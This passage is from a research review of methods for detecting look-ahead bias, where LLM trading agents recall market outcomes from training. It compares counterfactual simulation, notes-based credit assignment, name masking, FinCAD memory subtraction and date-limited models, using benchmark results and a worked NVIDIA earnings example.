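Every component improved every measure on both assets, as one would hope if the design works. The simulator lowered Apple's PC from 0.4858 to 0.3115, which is unsurprising because it is meant to select for lower PC. It also raised returns by 8.6 percentage points on Apple (from 28.12% to 36.70%) and 34.1 on Tesla, which is the more important evidence.

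Those gains come from two assets in a single year. On Apple, the Sharpe ratio rose by 0.23, which is small compared with the standard error of about 1 for one year of returns. The two versions probably made many of the same trades, so the error on the difference should be smaller, but calculating it requires their daily returns. Wang found a gap of about 5 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, so chance could account for a good deal of an 8.6-point gain in one run.

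Adding the simulator also adds another round of selection, so the improvement could come from comparing more programs rather than from the altered histories. A simple control would replace the simulator's choices with random choices among the same number of programs. Another would reward programs for making the right change instead of any change. If either did as well as FactFin, the current rule would explain little of the improvement.

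The top row of the table raises a more basic problem with PC. A finished program runs without GPT-4o, so it can recall past outcomes only if the model wrote them into the code. Yet the simplest version of FactFin kept 62% of its decisions on Apple and 67% on Tesla, compared with 66% and 72% for HedgeAgents, which has the model make the decisions.

The program's figures are thus a rough estimate of q, the share of decisions that would stay the same without any recall. Putting them into the earlier formula for the share of recalled decisions gives estimates of about 10% for HedgeAgents on Apple, 14% for HedgeAgents on Tesla, and 62% for FinMem on Apple. Recall may therefore still be a serious problem for some agents.

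These estimates depend on two assumptions. One is that the program and the agents would react about equally to each edit if neither had any recall, though their designs differ. The other is that GPT-4o didn't write outcomes it recalled into the program. It could have done so openly, with a line that buys NVIDIA on any date in 2023, or subtly, by choosing a rule that would have worked on the prices it recalled. In the paper's formula, the model writes code from the market state on a given day. If GPT-4o wrote a new program for each date, it had many chances to do this.

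Writing code probably still reduces recall, since a developer can read a program and delete any line that names a company or a date. This makes the simulator's contribution hard to isolate, because it starts from programs that already offer little opportunity for recall.

### Changing the agent's notes instead of the market

Two other systems from 2026 leave the market history unchanged and vary the agent's written notes. These notes are the text store described at the start as "memory", so neither system removes outcomes stored in the model's weights. But both avoid the problem of the missing outcome, because removing a note changes the agent's trades without changing the market. As long as those trades are too small to affect prices, anyone can calculate what the other decision would have earned.

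*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) starts from a flaw in how trading agents learn from experience. After a decision, an agent typically credits the result to the notes it used. But most of the result comes from the market's move that day, which would have been the same whatever the agent decided. On three real benchmarks, the correlation between a note's credit and the market's performance ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

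MemTrial retrieves four notes for each decision and has the model write eight drafts, using the combinations that contain none, two or all four of them. Each note is then in half of the drafts. Its contribution is

average result of the drafts with the note − average result of the drafts without it

Suppose the market rises, and the four drafts with a note gain 4.1% on average while the four without it gain 4.3%. Ordinary credit would rate the note highly for the 4.1% gain, but its contribution is −0.2 percentage points.

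A contribution measured on one day is mostly noise, so MemTrial combines evidence from many dates and from notes with similar content. Before each date, it also predicts which notes will help, then compares the prediction with the contributions it measures afterwards, a check that FactFin lacks. It acts on its predictions only if they have been better than chance on at least ten earlier dates, with a p-value below 0.05. Otherwise it stays close to a portfolio with equal amounts of every asset.

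The table gives each method's return minus a penalty for risk, in per cent per month, except for InvestorBench, where the unit is hundredths of a per cent per day. In PlantedMem, the researchers planted useful, neutral and misleading notes, so they knew the quality of each. The other three use real markets and the agent's own notes.

| Benchmark | Equal amounts | Best earlier agent that learns from notes | Notes chosen by past contribution, no check | MemTrial | Decisions on which MemTrial trusted its predictions |
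|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantedMem | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 33.7% |
| PortBench (full data) | 2.02 | 1.63 | 1.49 | 1.98 | 0.0% |
| InvestorBench | 10.45 | 8.93 | 8.54 | 10.40 | 0.3% |
| ClassAlloc | 0.623 | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.613 | 14.6% |

The method works when there is something to learn. In one version of PlantedMem, after ten years of monthly decisions, MemTrial's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the notes' true quality, compared with 0.08 for ordinary credit.

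On real markets, the learned values did not carry over to unseen dates. On InvestorBench, the agent responded detectably to the notes on about 85% of days, but the notes' past contributions did not predict which ones would help next. Choosing notes by those contributions did worse than holding equal amounts. On ClassAlloc, where MemTrial's predictions passed the check most often, acting on them earned 0.05 points a month less than the cautious portfolio would have, with a standard error of 0.07.

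Wu and colleagues acknowledge that MemTrial's advantage over other agents on real markets comes from staying near the equal portfolio. When they gave the rival agents the same protection, all of them came within 1% of MemTrial on PortBench and InvestorBench. This raises doubts about FactFin's rule, which doesn't score how an input changes a decision, because even an exact measurement of those changes, scored with real prices, did not identify inputs that would help later.

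The researchers also ran a small test of recall. Before its cutoff, the underlying model without notes beat the equal portfolio on ClassAlloc by 0.08 points a month, and afterwards it trailed by the same amount. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Given only a date, models could recall how asset classes had performed in the following month if that month fell before the cutoff, but hardly at all if it fell later.

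### Running the whole system with and without notes

*ACE-Trader* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a coarser comparison. Its system has a trader, which proposes a portfolio, and a critic, which looks for evidence against the proposal before the trader makes a final choice. Each day the system runs this process with and without notes, starting from the same account. The difference in return after costs becomes a label, "helped" or "hurt", and small networks learn from these labels which notes to retrieve. The language model's weights stay fixed, as in FactFin.

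Every note used that day gets the same label, so a useless note can get credit for what a good one did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the label does not measure what any single note contributed, but they isolate the effect of the critic's advice by comparing the trader's first and final proposals at the same prices. On 17 June 2026, for example, the trader wanted to buy more Amazon shares because the RSI was very low. The critic pointed out the price was still falling, and the trader cancelled the purchase. Over the next five trading days, the revised portfolio returned 0.07%, while the original would have lost 0.01%.

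The main test used 33 US shares from January to June 2026, after the documented cutoffs of all the language models involved.

| Strategy | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language model, prompted directly | −19.72% | −1.39 | 25.05% |
| ACE-Trader without learned retrieval or linked notes | 5.53% | 0.82 | 7.81% |
| Equal amounts of all 33 shares | 8.68% | 1.38 | 5.33% |
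| NASDAQ index | 12.82% | 1.34 | 12.84% |
| ACE-Trader | 12.44% | 2.02 | 5.21% |

ACE-Trader earned more than all 22 active baselines. It earned slightly less than the NASDAQ index, but with much less risk. Recall can't explain this result, but chance could explain much of ACE-Trader's lead in Sharpe ratio over the passive portfolios. Its ratio was 0.65 higher than the equal portfolio's, a difference of less than half the standard error for a six-month trial.

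The choice of settings is also a concern. Two numbers control how ACE-Trader explores new notes and how quickly it discounts old results. Zhou and colleagues set both to 0.8 and report that they did no tuning on the test period. But they had no separate validation data, and when they later varied the two numbers, 0.8 gave the highest test-period return for each. The return dropped sharply when the exploration number was 1.0.

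## Comparison with masking, memory subtraction and date-limited models

FactFin alters an agent's evidence, but a tester can also try to remove recall while keeping the real figures and outcome. The tester can hide the names and dates that prompt recall, subtract recall's influence from the model's output, or use a model whose training text ends before the test period begins. Unlike tests that use edited earnings reports, these methods can still estimate what a strategy would have earned.

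### Hiding names and dates

Masking is an identifier edit that replaces a real name or date with a meaningless code. *From Knowing to Doing* uses it in KTD-Fin, a benchmark from May 2026 in which ten agents trade the 300 Chinese shares of the CSI 300 index. Each agent runs on a different company's language model, and the trial covers January 2024 to April 2026. The agents see prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Each share keeps its code throughout a run and gets a new one in the next. The software also masks whatever the agents' research tools return.

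To check the mask, the researchers gave ten models 200 masked records and asked for the share and the date. The best model had the right share among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the share and the date (to within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time. Five random guesses out of 300 shares would include the right one only 1.7% of the time, so the best model probably recognized some shares, although the paper describes these rates as close to chance. Recognizing a share could help the model a little even without the date, if it remembers which companies did well over several years.

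Masking changed the reasons one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its trades. With real names, it called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and another company a defensive utility, although the data contained nothing about either business. With codes in place of names, it cited only returns, volatility and similar figures. It still described the companies when only the dates were masked, so the descriptions came mainly from the names.

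Knowing that Moutai sells liquor, as any investor did in 2024, is different from recalling its share price. The paper's best evidence of real recall is a comment about a jump in a chip-maker's share price on 18 October, which, according to the paper, the data could not have revealed. But the agent's tools return daily prices, so they may have shown the jump.

The researchers also compared Step-3.5-Flash's returns with and without the mask over ten periods of about 43 trading days. The table gives the median return.

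| What the model could use | Real names and dates | Both masked |
|---|---|---|
| Names or codes only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A fixed table of market data | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The model traded and lost money when given only names, but stayed in cash when given only codes. When the model had market data, masking changed its median return by less than 0.3 percentage points, up in one setting and down in the other. Masking therefore affected the model's explanations much more than its results.

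The other nine models traded only on masked data, so nobody knows whether real names would have raised their returns. Their results still show that removing recall is not enough to establish skill. *From Knowing to Doing* splits each agent's return into what the whole market earned, what the agent's preferred types of share earned (volatile or recently rising ones, for example), and what its choice of individual shares added. The table shows these three parts for four of the ten agents, in percentage points.

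| Model | Whole market | Types of share | Individual shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

All ten agents gained from the market and from the types of share they preferred. Nine lost on their choice of individual shares, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, roughly broke even on its choices. An agent could therefore earn 70% with its memory largely blocked and still show no skill at picking individual shares.

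In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) mask news as well as prices. Their system, BlindTrade, replaces Apple's ticker with a code such as "STOCK_0026" and replaces "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" in headlines. Four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the shares in the S&P 500, and separately trained programs turn the scores into a portfolio.

From January to August 2025, BlindTrade had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 0.64 for an S&P 500 fund. In a longer test that also included 2024 and used slightly different settings, BlindTrade's ratio was 0.69 and the fund's was 1.06. BlindTrade did poorly in 2024, the year Gemini is more likely to have seen in training, so there is little sign that recall drove the results.

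It is unclear whether the mask caused this. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that they never ran the system with real names for comparison. Their prompts also give the real date, which was enough to change economic forecasts in Eliseev and Seleznev's tests. To check for leaks, Jeon and Lee shuffled BlindTrade's scores among the shares and found that the scores no longer predicted returns. That result can't rule out recall, because shuffling would also destroy a signal that came from memory.

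### What masking removes besides memory

Masking a company's name can remove useful evidence. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) imagine two companies that each announce 10,000 job cuts. The cuts suggest deepening trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may suggest discipline at a profitable technology company. Once an editor masks the names and numbers, the two announcements are identical.

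To measure this loss separately from recall, they used transcripts of earnings calls held after the training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model estimated the probability that S&P would lower each company's credit rating within a year. It made separate estimates from the original transcript and two masked versions, one with placeholders for names, places and numbers, and one that a language model had also paraphrased.

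The original transcripts gave better predictions than either masked version, and recall can't explain the difference because the model had no outcomes to recall. When Wu, Yang and colleagues put the original and masked estimates into one regression, the masked ones added nothing detectable. Masking also made predictions worse with two other OpenAI models, although for one of these, GPT-4o, the masked estimates may have added a little to the original ones.

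They describe the loss with a simple equation. If R is the estimate from the original text and A the estimate from the masked text, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, then

A = ρR + u

where ρ is the correlation between the two and u is whatever masking adds at random. If A contains no useful information beyond R, it explains only ρ² as much of the variation in outcomes. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, masking would lose 36% of the explanatory power. A researcher who saw such a drop in an ordinary backtest could easily mistake it for the removal of look-ahead bias.

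Keeping either the numbers or the names of companies and people restored more of the lost information than keeping places did. Wu, Yang and colleagues also asked the model to quote the passage behind each judgement. They attribute about 41% of the loss to the model losing its evidence or switching to a different passage, and the rest to it judging the same passage differently.

KTD-Fin avoids much of this loss because it keeps every figure and has no text to damage. Text is harder to mask well. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can often identify the company and date from the masked text. Removing more clues to prevent this also removes more evidence.

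### Subtracting the remembered answer

Li, Wang and Ma leave the name and date in place and try to remove the memory from the output instead. Their method, FinCAD, uses the scores that a language model gives to every possible next word or word fragment before choosing one. It runs the model on two prompts. One contains the full market data, and the other contains the company, the date and the same task but no data, along with an instruction meant to bring out what the model remembers. FinCAD then combines the scores:

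adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

The number α sets how strongly FinCAD subtracts the memory. To see why it matters, suppose that the score with the data is E + wM, where E is what the data justify, M is the score from memory, and w is the weight that memory has in the decision. Substituting this gives

adjusted score = (1 + α)E + [w(1 + α) − α]M

Memory subtraction removes the memory term only when its strength, α, equals w / (1 − w), where w is the weight of memory in the decision. If w is 1/4, α must be 1/3. A lower α leaves some of the memory in the decision, and a higher one pushes the decision away from the remembered outcome.

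Nobody can observe w, so FinCAD estimates a strength from the model's confidence. It asks the model to complete a sentence such as "After 25 May 2022, NVIDIA stock went" and compares the probabilities of "up" and "down". From these it calculates an uncertainty H, which is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly split. It then sets

α = α_max × min(1, σ / σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H) / Δ)

up to a fixed limit. Here H̄ is the model's average uncertainty about the company on 12 dates between 2006 and 2015, and σ is how much that uncertainty varies from date to date. The other symbols are constants, and σ_ref and Δ differ between models.

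FinCAD therefore subtracts strongly when a model is usually unsure about a company but unusually sure about it on one date, which may mean it remembers what happened then. If the model is equally sure on every date, FinCAD treats its confidence as a general opinion and subtracts nothing. This preserves a harmless belief that NVIDIA is a strong company, but it would also preserve the memories of a model that remembered every quarter equally well.

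An automatic search picks the instruction for the memory prompt by looking for wording that helps the model name the direction of past share prices. For three of the five models tested in most detail, the search kept its plain starting instruction, which asks the model to recall what it knows from training. For Microsoft's Phi-4, it produced a request to judge a company's "financial resilience", and for Starling-7B, a question about the takeover of a rival. Prompts like these two might bring out general opinions about a company more than remembered prices.

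The five models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, they traded NVIDIA, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon separately, using summaries of past prices. Over 2010–2020, which precedes every model's cutoff, the correction lowered the final portfolio value most for Starling-7B, by an average of 67.1%. The average fall was 45.4% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19.1% for Phi-4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value rose by an average of 26.5%, mostly because of one large gain on Apple.

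These changes are corrections only if memory had inflated the results by about that much. Yet even before subtraction, the Qwen agent did worse than buy-and-hold on all five shares. On NVIDIA, $100,000 grew to $1.38 million with buy-and-hold, $1.09 million with the ordinary agent, and $237,000 with FinCAD. Memory may have encouraged the agent to keep its shares, but the price rose nearly fourteenfold, so any change that made the agent hold less NVIDIA would have produced a similar fall in returns.

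The results from 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, are better evidence that FinCAD targets memory. For the same five companies, it set its strength to zero on every day for Phi-4 and changed Qwen's results on only two of the stocks. It was less selective with six smaller companies, where it raised the final value of Qwen's 2025 portfolios by 21.0% on average, even though Qwen could not have remembered that year's outcomes.

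Li, Wang and Ma also tested whether FinCAD makes backtests on old data a better guide to which model will do well later. They had eleven models trade an S&P 500 fund over 2010–2020 and again over 2025, and ranked the models by Sharpe ratio in each period. They then averaged the rank correlation between the two periods across every possible group of seven models.

| Treatment of the 2010–2020 backtest | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
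|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Masked names | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction not to use later knowledge | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

FinCAD did best, but its advantage depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which came second in the untreated backtest and seventh in 2025. FinCAD moved it to fifth in the backtest. When Li, Wang and Ma excluded Qwen2.5-14B, FinCAD no longer improved the correlation between the backtest and 2025 results. The 2025 ranking is also noisy, since it comes from a single year of trading in one fund, with one run per model.

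FinCAD also has practical limits. A tester needs the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide, and has to run the model twice for every piece of output. Nobody has tested it on the much larger models behind most current agents. When the researchers always took the highest-scoring output, FinCAD rarely changed a decision, so they added some randomness to the selection. Subtraction can also damage a model's other abilities. At a fixed strength, it lowered DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 21.3 points, although the other four models' average accuracy over five tests fell by less than 2 points or rose.

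### Models whose training stops at a date

A model can't recall an outcome that its training text never contained. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two model families on this principle, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The first versions had only 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of suitable text from before 2000, so ChronoBERT's training repeated the same text dozens of times. Each later version started from the previous one and trained on newer text. Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT as their memory-free baseline.

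The researchers used these models to predict the next day's share returns from headlines between 2008 and 2023. A portfolio based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio comparable to one based on Llama 3.1, a much larger model without date limits. They conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. In their design, the language model only turns headlines into lists of numbers, and a regression fitted to earlier returns makes the forecast. The bias could be larger when a language model makes the trading decision itself.

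*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers sorted pages by the date a web crawler collected them, because a page collected in 2015 can't report what happened in 2016.

Teaching the models to answer questions could also have leaked later knowledge, since the usual training examples come from present-day people or models. Yan, Tang and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's documents. A program then rejected any pair containing words that were not in the source document, apart from connecting words such as conjunctions. This kept out later facts, although the modern model still chose what to ask.

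They used the models to measure look-ahead bias on 61,290 company headlines. First, the version whose training data ended the year before rated each year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. Then the 2024 version rated all the headlines.

| | Previous year's version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day return per standard deviation of the rating | 0.283% | 0.330% |
| Sharpe ratio | 3.20 | 3.65 |

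The version with access to later text therefore had a Sharpe ratio about 14% higher. The "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points in the paper's abstract is the return associated with a one-standard-deviation difference between the two versions' ratings, so it doesn't mean that look-ahead bias almost doubled the effect. Some of the increase in the Sharpe ratio may also have come from the 2024 version being slightly more capable, though Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely.

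The main drawback of date-limited models is their low ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the DatedGPT models scored 23% to 26%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary models of similar size did little better, so the low scores are due more to size than to the date limit. Training one DatedGPT version took about 2,000 hours on a high-end chip, and a model large enough to run a capable agent would need far more. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out that developers must also select the text and retrain for each new cutoff.

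A date-limited model's success is therefore more informative than its failure. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes the accuracy of its question-answering versions as a conservative lower bound on what is possible without leakage. If such a model predicts returns, recall can't explain all of the predictability, but if it fails, it may be too weak for the task.

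Date-limited models still need to be checked for text from after their cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff that correctly said who was US president in 1936, which suggests that later text had leaked into its training data.

### One earnings day, four methods

Suppose an agent running on GPT-4o buys NVIDIA shares after the company's results of 25 May 2022, and a tester wants to know why. The table shows how each method could help the tester find out.

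| Method | What the model receives | What the tester can detect | What the method destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The real figures, with codes for the company, its products and the date | Whether the decision depends on the name or date | Knowledge of the business that investors had at the time |
| FinCAD | The real record, and a second prompt without the figures | How far the decision moves when the remembered view is subtracted | Reasonable opinions about NVIDIA, if the subtraction is too strong |
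| DatedGPT's 2021 version | The real record | Whether a model that can't know the outcome also finds the news good | Most of the ability of a large model |
| Driver edit | Weaker figures with the real name and date | Whether the decision depends on the earnings | The real outcome, and with it any measure of profit |

Masking must hide NVIDIA's exact revenue as well as its name, because the revenue also identifies the company. The tester could scale the figures so that this revenue becomes 100, the previous year's becomes 68.3 and the outlook for the next quarter becomes 97.7. Growth rates stay the same, although a model might still recognize an unusual combination of them. If the agent holds instead of buying when the data is masked, the name or date affected its decision. The agent could have recalled the surge in NVIDIA's shares or used the fact that the company was already a leading maker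 of chips for data centres.

FinCAD needs a model's internal scores, so the tester would have to use an open model instead of GPT-4o. Suppose this model's score for "buy" is 1.0 above its score for "hold" when it sees the data, and 2.0 above when it answers from memory. With only these two options, it buys with a probability of 73%. If FinCAD subtracts memory at a strength of 1/3, the adjusted difference is 4/3 × 1.0 − 1/3 × 2.0 = 0.67, and the probability falls to 66%. At a strength of 1, the difference is zero and the probability is 50%. FinCAD's average strength for NVIDIA in 2010–2020 ranged from 0.22 to 1.12 across the five models, so the conclusion could depend heavily on an estimate of strength that nobody can check.

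DatedGPT's 2021 version was trained only on data from before the surge. If it rates the news as good, the figures and earlier knowledge of the company are enough to support that rating. The rating doesn't show why GPT-4o bought, since GPT-4o may have had a different reason.

None of these three methods can expose an agent that buys NVIDIA stock regardless of what the company reports. With the company's identity masked, the agent could still buy if it tends to buy most stocks. A date-limited model with a similar habit would rate any NVIDIA headline as good, and memory subtraction might not remove the habit because FinCAD is designed to preserve general opinions. Each result would look like sound reasoning because NVIDIA's figures were strong that quarter.

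Only a driver edit can show whether the agent would have decided differently if the quarter had been bad. The tester would use the consistent version of the weak quarter, with revenue of $6.92 billion and a lower outlook, and check whether the agent still buys.

The tester can learn more by combining the driver edit with masking. Suppose that repeated runs gave these probabilities of buying:

| | Real earnings | Weak earnings | Effect of the earnings |
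|---|---|---|---|
| Real name and date | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Masked | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

This agent can use the earnings but mostly ignores them when it sees NVIDIA's name and the date. Masking alone would have shown only a fall from 90% to 75% and missed most of the problem. The cause could be recall or NVIDIA's reputation, so the tester should repeat all four trials on a quarter after GPT-4o's cutoff. If the name still suppresses the effect of the earnings in that quarter, reputation is the better explanation.
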